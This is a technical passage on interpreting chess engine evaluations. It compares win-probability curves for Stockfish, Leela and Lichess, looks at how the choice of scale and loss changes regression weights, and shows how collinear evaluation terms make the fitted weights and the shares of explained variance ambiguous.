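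The number of positions makes the fit look more precise than it is, because all the positions from one game share a result. The University at Buffalo notes describe the same problem in their own human data. With two million games, random error is still a minor concern. A more important limitation is that the curve describes one kind of game, played between equal opponents from unbalanced openings, with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds per move.

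### Draws and the flat stretch around equality

At a material count of 58, dividing a and b by 304 gives a = 1 pawn and b = 0.199 pawns. At an evaluation of 0, each side wins 0.66% of games and 98.7% are draws. At +0.50, the stronger side wins 7.5% and loses 0.05%, so V is about 0.07. At +1.00, it wins 50% and almost never loses, so V is 0.50. The first half-pawn adds about 0.07 to V, and the second adds more than 0.4.

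| Evaluation in pawns | V, Lichess | V, Leela (May 2019) | V, Stockfish (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +0.25 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| +0.50 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| +0.75 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| +1.00 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| +1.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| +2.00 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| +3.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Leela's old curve and Stockfish's current one nearly agree at +1.00, but at +0.25 Leela's value is about seven times Stockfish's. The Lichess curve is close to Stockfish's up to +0.50 and far below it from +1.00 onwards. The choice of curve can therefore change how decided a whole sample appears. Press and Golubev's positions, in which one side has an advantage of 125 to 250 centipawns, range from 0.23 to 0.43 on the Lichess curve but from 0.78 to almost 1 on Stockfish's, which makes nearly all of them close to decided.

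The curve is nearly flat around 0 because of draws. When two very strong players are level, a small advantage usually isn't enough to win. It mostly makes the draw more comfortable, which has little effect on V. Each further centipawn turns a substantial number of draws into wins only when the advantage is close to the amount needed to win. Stockfish's curve rises by 0.066 per pawn at 0 and by 1.25 per pawn at +1.00, about nineteen times as fast.

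A single tanh can't do this, because tanh(cx) is steepest at 0 whatever the value of c. Setting c to give the correct 0.50 at +1.00 produces 0.27 at +0.50, more than three times Stockfish's value. Setting c to match Stockfish at +0.50 produces only 0.15 at +1.00. Adding a constant inside the tanh moves the steepest part towards positions where one player is ahead, but the curve then no longer gives 0 at 0 and fits worse where the other player is ahead.

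The algebra shows what is missing. Because a logistic is a shifted and rescaled tanh, Stockfish's formulas give

V(x) = W(x) − W(−x) = ½ tanh((x − a) / 2b) + ½ tanh((x + a) / 2b).

This is the average of two tanh curves, one centred on +a, where draws turn into wins, and one centred on −a, where draws turn into losses. The flat stretch lies between the two centres. If a is 0, the curves coincide, so V is a single tanh and there are no draws at any evaluation.

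In this model the draw probability at an evaluation of 0 is tanh(a / 2b). Differentiating V shows that the curve is flatter at 0 than on either side exactly when tanh²(a / 2b) is greater than 1/3, that is, when the draw probability is above 1/√3, or about 58%. Below that, the curve is steepest at 0 and a single tanh has at least the right general shape. Stockfish's 98.7% is far above the threshold. Leela's 58% for the starting position is almost exactly on it, although that position slightly favours White and so isn't quite level. Whether McGrath and colleagues' tanh suited AlphaZero therefore depends on AlphaZero's draw probability for level positions, which can't be worked out from its single value output.

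The exact win probability at an evaluation of 0 is uncertain. When the developers introduced the model in 2020, they found that it matched the data best for win probabilities between 5% and 95%, and the 0.66% it gives at 0 is well below that range. It is more certain that the curve is flat around 0, since the Stockfish FAQ also describes 0.0 as a nearly certain draw and predicts that the draw rate will rise further as engines improve.

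### Converting a network's output

Converting V into centipawns magnifies small errors near equality. On Stockfish's curve, an error of 0.01 in V corresponds to about 15 centipawns at an evaluation of 0 but less than one centipawn at +1.00. The conversion also magnifies errors far from equality. At +2.00 the curve is within 0.01 of its maximum, so V hardly distinguishes a winning position from a completely winning one.

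A network that predicts wins and losses separately, as Leela's have done since July 2019, avoids some of this. Solving Stockfish's two formulas for x removes b:

x / a = (ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)) / (ln(1/L − 1) + ln(1/W − 1)),

where W and L are the network's win and loss probabilities. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* includes a sample line of output with 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses, so V is 0.114. The formula gives +0.38. Reading 0.114 off Stockfish's 2026 curve instead gives +0.59, because that curve assumes far more draws than Leela predicted here. The Lichess curve gives +0.62, and Leela's own formulas from March 2018, April 2019 and May 2019 give +1.49, +0.52 and +0.20. The sample line itself shows 33 centipawns, which matches none of them. It is safer to save the probabilities than the displayed score.

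AlphaZero has only one output, so anyone who wants its evaluations in centipawns has to borrow a curve, along with that curve's assumption about draws. Converting Stockfish's centipawns to V has a different weakness, because the Fishtest counts use scores the engine reported during games, after a search, while a regression on human concepts uses the network's output without one. The network may miss a tactic that a search would find, so the engine won't necessarily win half of the positions that the network alone scores at +1.00. To convert the raw output properly, a researcher would have to record it for positions from finished games and fit a and b again.

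## How scale and loss change the weights and the explained share

Given a curve that converts between centipawns and V (win probability minus loss probability), a researcher can fit concepts to a network's evaluation in four ways. All four use the weighted sum S = b + w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ. They differ in whether the sum passes through the curve and whether errors are measured in centipawns or in V.

| Fit | Prediction | An extra pawn when far ahead | Positions that dominate the squared error | Extreme evaluations |
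|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line on centipawns | centipawns ≈ S | Adds as many centipawns as the first pawn | Lopsided ones | Forced wins need an invented number |
| Line on V | V ≈ S | Adds as much V as the first pawn | Those where the curve bends away from the line | Forced wins count as ±1, but predictions can pass ±1 |
| tanh on V | V ≈ tanh(S) | Adds less and less V | Those near equality | Forced wins count as ±1 and predictions stay inside |
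| Inverted curve | artanh(V) ≈ S | Adds as many centipawns as the first pawn | Those with V close to ±1 | V = ±1 has no finite counterpart |

On the Lichess curve, the first pawn of an advantage adds 0.18 to V and the tenth adds 0.02. A linear fit to V has to give both pawns the same value, so its prediction exceeds 1 when the advantage is large enough. Buro (1995), in *Statistical Feature Combination for the Evaluation of Game Positions*, raised this objection to predicting win probabilities with a plain weighted sum, and used a logistic link function instead. He fitted the weights of an Othello program to positions from about 60,000 games. In a 200-game match, the logistic version scored 61.8% against a version that also used squares and products of the features.

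The tanh fit and the inverted curve describe the same relationship between concepts and evaluation, but they weight the errors differently. The slope of tanh at a value V is 1 − V², so a small error e in S becomes an error of about (1 − V²)e in V. Squaring it gives

(V − tanh(S))² ≈ (1 − V²)² × (artanh(V) − S)².

The tanh fit is therefore roughly the inverted fit with each position weighted by (1 − V²)². On the Lichess curve this weight is 0.98 at +50 centipawns and 0.013 at +950, so an error of ten centipawns counts about 76 times as much in the nearly level position. Both fits give the same concept weights if the concepts predict the evaluation perfectly, but otherwise the tanh fit favours weights that predict well in nearly level positions.

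Near ±1, inverting the curve turns values of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 into 1,438, 2,064 and 2,690 centipawns, so rounding in the last decimal places of the network's output can move a position by hundreds of centipawns. Values of exactly ±1 become infinite. Buro had a related problem, in that the fitting procedure might not converge for positions labelled as certain wins or losses. He therefore treated a won position as 99 wins in 100.

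Centipawns have no natural value for a forced win. Spinnato (2025) notes in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* that engines often represent forced mates by arbitrary large constants. Since version 16, Stockfish has reported about 200 pawns (20,000 centipawns) when its search reaches a win in a tablebase, a database of solved endgames. When scores are squared, one such score counts as much as 160,000 positions at +50 centipawns. The network's evaluation without search never reaches these scores, because the engine keeps it below the tablebase range. Anyone who regresses searched evaluations has to remove these scores, cap them or convert them to V.

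### An example with two concepts

Suppose material is equal in 90% of a sample, and in the other 10% one side is 900 centipawns ahead, with White and Black ahead equally often. In every position, a positional term adds or subtracts 50 centipawns independently of material, and the network's evaluation is exactly the sum of material and this term.

In centipawns, material has a variance of 0.1 × 900² = 81,000 and the positional term a variance of 50² = 2,500. The positional term accounts for 2,500/83,500, or 3.0%, of the total variance.

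On the Lichess curve, the positional term moves V between −0.092 and +0.092 when material is equal, but only between 0.916 and 0.941 when White is 900 centipawns ahead in material. The variance of V over the whole sample is 0.0939. The variance among positions with the same material averages 0.0076, and only the positional term can produce it. The positional term's share of the total variance has risen to 8.1%.

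A linear fit to V can't capture all of that 8.1% because it gives the positional term a single weight. The term's effect on V is about seven times as large in level positions as in lopsided ones.

| Fit | Positional weight ÷ material weight, per centipawn | Explained by material | Explained by the positional term | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line on centipawns | 1.00 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
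| Line on V | 1.63 | 91.9% | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Inverted curve | 1.00 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |

In this example, a positional centipawn and a material centipawn count equally in the network's evaluation. A linear fit to V still gives the positional one 63% more weight, because most of the material differences lie where the curve is flat. A researcher who looked only at those weights might conclude that position affects the evaluation more than material does. The tanh fit recovers equal weights and explains all of the evaluation, but only because the example was built with the same curve.

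The share changes because the curve compresses large advantages more than small ones. An advantage of 900 centipawns is 18 times as large as one of 50, but only about 10 times as large on the Lichess curve. On Stockfish's September 2026 curve, which also flattens small advantages, the ratio is about 13 and the positional term's share is 4.8%. "Expected score" therefore doesn't fully specify a scale. The same network and sample give the positional term a share of 3.0%, 4.8% or 8.1%, depending on the unit and the curve.

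All three scales put the positions in the same order, from −950 to +950. A measure based only on ranks, such as Spearman's correlation, would therefore give a fixed set of predictions the same score on each scale. R² can differ between scales because it depends on squared distances, and a nonlinear curve stretches some distances more than others.

Switching from centipawns to the Lichess scale can lower or raise the explained share. In the example, a regression on material alone explains 97.0% of the variance in centipawns but 91.9% on the Lichess scale, because the variation it misses is mostly in level positions. Now suppose that lopsided positions have no positional term, and that the concepts match the network exactly in level positions but score every lopsided one at ±900, while the network scores half of those at ±600 and half at ±1,200. R² is then 90% in centipawns and 99% on the Lichess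 scale, because most of the errors now come from failing to separate winning positions from completely winning ones, which have nearly the same V.

### Squared and absolute error

For positions with identical concept scores, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean of their evaluations, and the one that minimizes absolute error is the median. The mean and median are equal when the evaluations are spread symmetrically, but a few extreme evaluations on one side move the mean away from the median.

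Exchanges produce such outliers. For example, a player might be a knight ahead in ten positions. In nine of them V is 0.6, and in the tenth the opponent is about to recapture, so V is 0. Squared error values the knight at the mean, 0.54, and absolute error values it at the median, 0.60. If a pawn is worth 0.18 under either loss, the knight is worth 3.0 pawns with squared error and 3.3 with absolute error.

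This may be why McGrath and colleagues found that squared error gave piece weights that were too low. Their human games do contain unfinished exchanges. They predicted Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's activations and examined the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 of these where the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen trade.

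However, calling a weight too low requires an expected value to compare it with. If McGrath and colleagues used the textbook values for this, their choice of loss made the later agreement with the textbook more likely. Pálsson and Björnsson's results partly ease this concern. They tried both losses on Stockfish's network and its hand-written evaluation, and squared error gave only slightly lower piece values. Both sets of values were close to the textbook, and comparing the two evaluations led to the same conclusion with either loss.

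The loss also affects the explained share. Least squares gives the highest possible R² on the positions used for the fit, so weights chosen by absolute error can only equal or lower it. In the knight example, always predicting the mean gives R² = 0, while always predicting the median gives −0.11. A low R² after an absolute-error fit may therefore partly reflect the choice of loss. A researcher who prefers absolute error can report, alongside R², how much the fit reduces total absolute error compared with always predicting the median.

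Huber loss squares small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size. Tang and colleagues adopted it for the networks they trained to predict piece values. Together with other changes, including a new scaling of the targets, it cut the average error of their simplest networks from about 132 to 78 centipawns. They didn't test the changes separately, and they measured success by absolute error, which favors a loss that resembles it.

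Engine developers also have to choose a loss when they train the evaluation network. In a forum thread, *TL;DR* (Tijink and others, 2026), the Stockfish developer Tomasz Sobczyk explains that early networks used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. The developers later moved to squared error and then to errors raised to the power 2.5, with some corrections, because that worked best in practice. The higher power gives large errors more weight than squaring does, so Stockfish's output is not exactly a mean, even before anyone fits a regression to it.

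### Why a removed queen costs only five pawns

Tang and colleagues also derived general piece values without fitting any weights, by taking the median change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when each type of piece is removed. Removing a pawn lowers the evaluation by a median of 154 centipawns, a rook by 579 and a queen by 790. Their published values in pawns use these medians. Using the means they also report gives lower values for every piece.

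| Piece | Textbook | From medians | From means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 | 3.29 | 3.06 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.54 | 3.29 |
| Rook | 5 | 3.77 | 3.69 |
| Queen | 9 | 5.14 | 4.92 |

The means are lower for much the same reason that squared error lowers regression weights, but here some pawns worth far more than usual raise the mean for pawns from 154 to 162 centipawns. In a companion dataset, 1.6% of the removal values exceeded five times the piece's standard value, and nearly all of these were for pawns.

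Neither average gives the rook a value near 5 or the queen a value near 9. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because Stockfish's evaluation has been calibrated to win probabilities since version 15.1. They argue that once a player has lost a knight or bishop, losing more material changes the expected result less and less.

The calibration only divides each of the engine's internal scores by the same number, so their ratios don't change.

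The divisor now varies with the material on the board, so removing a queen changes it slightly. The coefficients in Next Chess Move's September 2026 log, which applied until that month's update, give a divisor of 382 with all the pieces on the board and 386 with one queen missing. The coefficients that replaced them give 283 and 297. Compared with removing a pawn, this lowers the queen's value by less than 1% in the older version and by about 4% in the newer one. Without this effect, the queen's value of 5.14 would be 5.2 or 5.3. Stockfish 17 used earlier coefficients, but its divisor would have had to grow by about 75% on the loss of one queen to reduce a value of 9 to 5.14.

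The removal values also show that the displayed score doesn't follow win probability. On Stockfish's 2026 curve, V rises from 0 to 0.94 as the score goes from 0 to 154 centipawns, and it is almost 1 at 505, the typical change in score from removing a knight. If Tang and colleagues had measured removals in V, knights, bishops, rooks and queens would each have been worth about 1.07 pawns.

Most of the flattening must therefore already be in the internal score, which comes from the network and the search. The engine multiplies the network's output by a factor that falls as material leaves the board, but removing one queen lowers that factor by only a few per cent.

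Training is a more plausible cause. *Lightning module*, a file in the program that trains Stockfish's network, converts both the network's score and the target search score into expected results before comparing them. It can also blend the target with the actual result of the game. The conversion subtracts one S-shaped curve from another, as Stockfish's win-draw-loss model does. If two scores both correspond to an almost certain win, confusing them adds almost nothing to the training loss, so training does little to keep the network's score for a missing queen in proportion to its score for a missing knight.

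This explains why large scores might be inaccurate, but not why they would be too small. The developers tune the training curves separately, so those curves may flatten later than the one for displayed probabilities. Unusual positions are another possible cause. Strong players rarely lose a queen for nothing and play on, so the network may have seen few examples of this.

The rook's value is harder to explain by any kind of flattening, in which each extra unit of material adds less than the one before. Going from the average of a knight and a bishop to a rook adds only about 27 centipawns per textbook point, but going from a rook to a queen adds 53. Rooks that stand idle in the corners for much of a game could partly explain this. Tang and colleagues describe an opening position in which their network values a well-placed black bishop above three inactive rooks.

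Older versions of Stockfish can be used to test whether the calibration caused the low value of queens. More than a year before the calibration, Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added piece values to the output of the engine's "eval" command, which calculates them by removing each piece, evaluating the position and putting the piece back. If removing a queen already changed the evaluation by only about five pawns in 2021, the calibration can't be the cause. The command doesn't search, so a fair comparison would use evaluations without search from Stockfish 17 too.

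A low queen value from the removal method is also compatible with the value of about 9 that Pálsson and Björnsson found by regression in Stockfish 14.1. In ordinary games, a player with an extra queen has often given up a rook and a bishop for it, and the evaluation stays moderate. The regression estimates the queen's weight partly from such positions, while the removal method takes away a queen without compensation. If the internal score flattens for large advantages, the two methods can give different queen values for the same network.

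### Arguments for centipawns and for expected score

The main argument for centipawns is that hand-written concepts add up on that scale. This is why Pálsson and Björnsson chose a linear model and could compare each fitted weight with 1. Centipawns also preserve differences between winning positions, which matter when studying how a network distinguishes a good endgame from an overwhelming one.

If the network's score flattens for large advantages, a linear regression on centipawns will fit badly even when the concepts contain all the relevant information. Some of the variance that Pálsson and Björnsson's thirteen terms left unexplained could come from this curvature. Adding a link function to their regression would show how much.

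Expected score measures errors by their effect on the result. In the forum thread, Morgan Redding points out that mistaking a 99% chance of winning for 99.99% loses about as many points as mistaking 50% for 50.99%. An error of several pawns in a decided game may matter less than an error of a quarter of a pawn in a close one. Buro adds that evaluations from different phases of a game are comparable when they all refer to the result, whereas weights tuned separately for each phase may not be in the same unit.

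Spinnato's method divides an evaluation among the pieces by removing them in many combinations. This produces very unbalanced positions, and infinite or arbitrary mate scores would dominate the averages. He therefore used the Lichess curve to convert Stockfish's centipawns to a bounded scale. As a result, the piece contributions he calculates depend on the curve's assumptions about how quickly an advantage becomes decisive.

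For a network such as AlphaZero's, whose output is already V, a tanh fit keeps the concepts additive and the predictions within bounds without using a curve from another engine. For Stockfish, a linear fit to the internal score tests whether the network resembles the old sum of terms, while a fit to expected score tests whether the concepts capture differences that affect results. Running both takes little extra work once the evaluations and concept scores are saved. If the explained share is much higher on the expected-score scale, much of the disagreement in centipawns came from positions one side was already winning.

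## Why overlapping terms make weights ambiguous

On any scale, a fitted weight describes how the prediction changes when one term rises while the others stay fixed. In chess, terms rarely change one at a time. A player who wins a knight also gains its moves and attacks, so the same knight affects several of Stockfish's terms. The data then provide little evidence about each term's separate effect, and a weight can shrink, grow or turn negative while the predictions hardly change.

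### Terms that share ingredients

Much of the overlap is built into the formulas. Imbalance is the clearest case, because its only inputs are the piece counts that also determine most of the material score. Stockfish's 2022 code multiplies these counts in pairs, such as White's knights by White's pawns, gives each product a coefficient, sums the results and divides by 16. It counts the bishop pair as an extra "piece" for a side with more than one bishop. *Giraffe* had already described a polynomial for piece interactions in 2015.

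The 2022 middlegame coefficients give White these scores in the starting position when one black piece is removed or replaced by another. A pawn is 208 internal units.

| White's advantage | Imbalance score | In pawns |
|---|---|---|
| An extra pawn | 63 | 0.30 |
| An extra knight | 189 | 0.91 |
| An extra bishop (Black loses the pair) | 207 | 1.00 |
| An extra rook | −43 | −0.21 |
| An extra queen | 121 | 0.58 |
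| Two bishops and a knight against a bishop and two knights | 17 | 0.08 |

The knight scores so highly mainly because the formula rewards knights for each pawn on their own side. The rook's score is negative because a second rook partly duplicates the first. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a rook-pair penalty among the usual material adjustments and attributes this "principle of redundancy" to Larry Kaufman.

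The bishop pair has the largest coefficient in the formula, but having it instead of a second knight is worth only 17 units with all the pawns on the board and 45 with four pawns each, while an extra knight is worth 189. The weight on imbalance therefore depends heavily on how extra pieces affect the network's evaluation, and may be a poor measure of the bishop pair's effect. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* lists piece value, imbalance and the bishop pair separately, which works well for describing positions but would count the pair twice in a regression.

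Mobility also grows with the number of pieces, though less strictly. In the Stockfish 12 source code in Debian's archive, the mobility score is the sum of a bonus or penalty for each knight, bishop, rook and queen, based on how many suitable squares it attacks. An extra rook with seven such squares raises the mobility score by 31 units in the middlegame and 121 in the endgame, but an extra knight with only one lowers the middlegame score by 53.

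Some terms use other terms as inputs. King safety starts from a "king danger" total that includes the attacker's lead in mobility and drops by 873 if the attacker has no queen. The code then squares the total, so raising it from 1,000 to 1,100 increases the middlegame penalty from 244 to 295. The space term multiplies the number of safe central squares by a factor that depends on how many pieces and pawns the side still has. With no blocked pawns, a safe square is worth 10.6 units to a side with all 16 pieces and pawns and 5.1 to a side with 12.

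The "winnable" term overlaps most with the others because it adjusts their sum. In a version of the code on a University of Vermont page, the function takes the running total directly as an input. When each side has only a bishop and pawns, the bishops move on opposite colours, and the stronger side has one passed pawn, Stockfish 12 multiplies the score by 22/64, apart from a smaller correction for features such as the kings' positions. A total of +208 becomes about +72, so winnable is −136, and for a total of −208 it is +136. In these endings, winnable is roughly −0.66 times the sum of the other terms.

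### Terms that rise together in play

Material and mobility would be correlated even if their formulas shared nothing. A player who is outplaying an opponent tends to get active pieces first, then threats, then extra material. Gambits weaken this correlation, because a player gives up a pawn for activity. The strength of the correlation therefore depends on which positions the researcher samples.

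A researcher who wants to separate material from mobility can find positions with less material but more mobility. However, no position has a bishop pair and only one bishop, so "holding the other terms fixed" needs careful interpretation for the bishop pair.

*Comments on piece values*, a Lichess blog post, gives a mild example. It fits piece values to the results of engine games and gets 2.97 pawns for a bishop in the middlegame. With a bishop-pair term added, the bishop is worth 2.92 and the pair another 0.46, so a second bishop is worth 3.38. Both 2.97 and 2.92 are reasonable values for a bishop, but 2.97 averages over extra bishops that complete a pair and extra bishops that don't, while 2.92 is only for a bishop that doesn't.

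### How overlap inflates the variance of a weight

For an ordinary least-squares regression with independent errors of equal variance, the sampling variance of a fitted weight is approximately

Var(ŵⱼ) = σ² / (n sⱼ²) × 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²).

Here n is the number of positions, σ² is the variance of the residuals and sⱼ² is the variance of term j. To get Rⱼ², the researcher leaves the value output aside and regresses term j on the other terms. It is the share of the term's variance that they can reproduce. The last factor is the *variance inflation factor*, or VIF:

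VIFⱼ = 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²).

| Rⱼ² | VIF | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.64 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 |

If Rⱼ² is 1, the VIF is infinite and the data can't determine the weight. This can easily happen with Stockfish 8's terms, because the engine supplies many of them as a score for White, a score for Black and the difference. In a regression on all three, each can be calculated exactly from the other two.

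Textbooks and papers disagree about what VIF signals a problem. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) suggests looking more closely when the VIF is above 5, while *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) cites a VIF of 10 as the usual sign of severe overlap. The simulation study *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results* (2026) notes that there is little guidance on the thresholds at which overlap matters in practice.

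These thresholds are probably too strict as a test of precision for the chess studies. A VIF of 10 raises a weight's variance as much as losing nine tenths of the positions would. Both teams fitted 100,000 positions, and 10,000 would still be enough to estimate a weight closely. McGrath and colleagues drew theirs from 100,000 games, which is only about one position per game on average. Their tanh curve and absolute-error loss change the exact formula, but overlap inflates the variance in the same way. Neither team gives the VIFs or the correlations between terms when describing its regression, but sampling error is unlikely to be the main problem with their weights.

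### Two terms correlated at 0.8

Suppose a regression has two terms, material and mobility, and that these and the value output all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The terms correlate at r = 0.8. Material correlates with the value output at 0.7 and mobility at 0.6. The least-squares weights are

material: (0.7 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.22 / 0.36 = 0.61

mobility: (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.04 / 0.36 = 0.11.

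Mobility predicts the value output almost as well as material does, but its weight is less than a fifth of material's. In positions where mobility is one standard deviation above average, material is on average 0.8 standard deviations above its own. Material alone predicts an average value of 0.56 for these positions, and the actual average is 0.60. The weight on mobility has to account only for the remaining 0.04, using the 36% of mobility's variance that material doesn't reproduce.

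If mobility's correlation with the value output falls to 0.5, the remainder is −0.06. Mobility's weight becomes −0.06 / 0.36 = −0.17 and material's rises to 0.83, while the explained share rises only from 49.4% to 50.0%. More mobile positions still have higher values on average. The negative weight means only that, among positions with equal material, those with more mobility have somewhat lower values. Mobility's weight also turns negative, to −0.16, if the correlations with the value output stay at their original levels and the overlap between the terms rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

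The data determine the combined effect of material and mobility better than the split between them, because opposite errors in the two weights largely cancel. Suppose the material weight falls by 0.2, from 0.61 to 0.41, and the mobility weight rises by 0.2, from 0.11 to 0.31. The prediction changes by 0.2 × (mobility − material), which is small in most positions because the two terms are usually close. R² falls only from 0.494 to 0.478, even though the ratio of the material weight to the mobility weight drops from 5.5 to 1.3. Adding 0.2 to both original weights would cut R² to 0.350.

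How the weight is split between material and mobility matters in positions where the two standardized terms differ in sign. If material is one standard deviation above average and mobility is one below, the original weights predict 0.50 and the altered weights predict 0.10. A regression that predicts well in ordinary games can therefore fail in gambits.

More positions reduce the sampling error. In the original example, mobility's weight is 0.11. With 100 positions, its standard error is about 0.12, so even its sign is uncertain. With 100,000 positions, the standard error is 0.004, so the weight is about 30 standard errors from zero.

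Even this precise weight doesn't show that the network responds to mobility. The network might respond to a third quantity, such as its own estimate of how effective the pieces are, and to neither term as Stockfish defines it. Suppose this quantity correlates at 0.97 with material, 0.83 with mobility and 0.72 with the value output, and nothing else links the three. Then the correlation is 0.8 between material and mobility, 0.7 between material and the value output, and 0.6 between mobility and the value output, so the regression returns the same weights of 0.61 and 0.11. A million more positions of the same kind would confirm those weights without showing whether the network responds to the two terms or to the third quantity.

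### AlphaZero's negative weight on imbalance

The small negative weight on imbalance in the 2021 preprint by McGrath and colleagues could come from overlap with material, because imbalance can act as a correction to the piece values in the material term. This explanation is simpler than the alternative, that AlphaZero gives a lower value to positions that Stockfish's imbalance formula rewards.

For example, suppose the material term scores an extra knight at 3.0 pawns and an extra rook at 5.0, and imbalance adds 0.9 for the knight and −0.2 for the rook, as in the 2022 code. (Stockfish 8 used somewhat different coefficients.) Now suppose a network values the knight at 2.90 and the rook at 5.05. The weights that reproduce both values are 1.005 for material and −0.13 for imbalance:

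knight: 1.005 × 3.0 − 0.13 × 0.9 ≈ 2.90

rook: 1.005 × 5.0 + 0.13 × 0.2 ≈ 5.05.

This network assigns slightly less value to knights than the material term does, and slightly more to rooks. It assigns no bonus or penalty to bishop pairs or any other combination of pieces, yet its weight on imbalance is negative.

Leaving passed pawns out of the regression could have the same effect, if imbalance tends to be high when passed pawns are scarce. The weight is close to zero in the later journal version, which is another reason not to read much into the minus sign.

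A few more results would help separate these explanations. The easiest to get is the plain correlation between imbalance and the value output. If it is positive, the weight on imbalance is negative only because the regression includes other terms. The researchers could also replace the material score with separate counts for each piece type, so that the regression fits the piece values itself. If the negative weight on imbalance then disappeared, it had probably been correcting the piece values used in the material score.

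To test the bishop pair itself, researchers could take many positions in which one side has two bishops, replace one bishop with a knight on the same square, and record how the value output changes. They would have to exclude positions where the new knight creates or removes a tactic, and account for the change in mobility. If removing the pair raised the output on average by more than the change in mobility and the usual difference between a knight and a bishop could explain, that would be evidence that the pair itself lowers AlphaZero's evaluation.

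### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can stabilise the weights by removing or combining terms, or by adding a rule for choosing among weights that fit about equally well. The table applies the usual methods to the two-term example, once with a correlation of 0.6 between mobility and the value output and once with 0.5. Each pair lists the weight for material first.

| Method | Weights (0.6) | R² | Weights (0.5) | R² |
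|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.494 | 0.83, −0.17 | 0.500 |
| Drop mobility | 0.70, none | 0.490 | 0.70, none | 0.490 |
| One shared weight | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.469 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0.400 |
| Ridge penalty | 0.45, 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.471 |
| Lasso penalty | 0.50, 0 | 0.450 | 0.50, 0 | 0.450 |
| Orthogonalise, material first | 0.70, 0.07 | 0.494 | 0.70, −0.10 | 0.500 |
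| Orthogonalise, mobility first | 0.37, 0.60 | 0.494 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.500 |

Dropping a term shifts the effect it shares with other terms into their weights. Without mobility, material's weight rises to 0.70 because it now includes the effect of the mobility that usually comes with extra material. That weight is useful for predicting the evaluation from material alone, but it no longer separates the two concepts. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson replaced material and imbalance with piece counts and simple features such as the bishop pair, which made the weights easier to read but no longer comparable with the hand-written weight of 1. Some overlap remained, since a player with two bishops against one has both an extra bishop and the bishop pair.

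Grouping works best for related terms, such as material and imbalance, which both depend on the pieces and which Stockfish adds at equal weight. It worsens the fit if the network treats the grouped terms differently. In the example, a shared weight lowers R² by 0.025 when both terms have positive weights, and by 0.100 when mobility's weight is negative.

Penalties keep all the terms but discourage large weights. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the squared error, and the lasso adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values. The table uses multiples of 0.2 for ridge and 0.4 for the lasso, with the squared error averaged over positions. Ridge pulls the weights of overlapping terms towards each other. In the second example it changes mobility's weight from −0.17 to +0.05, which looks more sensible to a chess player, but the change comes from the penalty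 and not from the data. The lasso can set weights to exactly zero. Here it gives both networks the same weights, which hides the difference between them.

*Regularized Machine Learning for System Identification of Ship Free-Running Manoeuvres* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a model of how ships turn. Using fewer terms lowered the VIFs substantially, and ridge stabilised the estimates without discarding any terms. The lasso made the model easier to interpret but risked removing terms that matter in manoeuvres outside the data. A lasso fitted mostly to middlegames could likewise drop a passed-pawn term that matters in endgames. Both chess teams used penalties when they trained probes on a network's activations, but not when they regressed its output on concepts.

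Orthogonalising replaces the terms with new ones that don't correlate. With material first, the researcher keeps material unchanged and replaces mobility with the part of it that material can't predict. The predictions and R² are the same as in the ordinary regression, but all the shared variation is now attributed to material. Starting with mobility attributes it to mobility instead, and material's weight falls from 0.70 to 0.37. A researcher who thinks mobility largely results from having pieces has a reason to put material first, but the regression can't confirm that choice.

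Chang and Chen (2025), in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*, note that there are infinitely many ways to orthogonalise a set of terms. R. M. Johnson proposed one in 1966 that doesn't require putting the terms in order. It finds the uncorrelated variables closest to the original terms. In the first example, the new variables have weights of 0.60 and 0.37. The new "material" variable correlates at 0.89 with material but also at 0.45 with mobility, so its weight of 0.60 is not a weight for material alone.

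## Rules for dividing the explained share among overlapping terms

Overlap makes individual weights unstable, so researchers who want to rank concepts often divide the total explained share among them instead. Different rules for crediting variance that two terms could each explain produce very different results for the same regression.

### What each share measures

In the two-term example, material and mobility correlate at 0.8 with each other, and at 0.7 and 0.6 with the value output. A term on its own explains the square of its correlation with the value output, which is 0.49 for material and 0.36 for mobility. These shares add up to 0.85, but a regression on both terms explains only

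R² = (0.49 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.178 / 0.36 = 0.494.

A term's *unique share* is how much the explained variance falls when that term is dropped from the regression. It is 0.494 − 0.36 = 0.134 for material and 0.494 − 0.49 = 0.004 for mobility. Either term can explain the remaining 0.356 without the other.

*Sequential shares* come from adding the terms one at a time. If material goes first, it gets 0.49 and mobility gets 0.004. If mobility goes first, it gets 0.36 and material gets 0.134. Both orders account for the whole 0.494, but the term that goes first takes all of the overlap. The *Shapley share* is the average over the orders:

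material: (0.490 + 0.134) / 2 = 0.312

mobility: (0.360 + 0.004) / 2 = 0.182.

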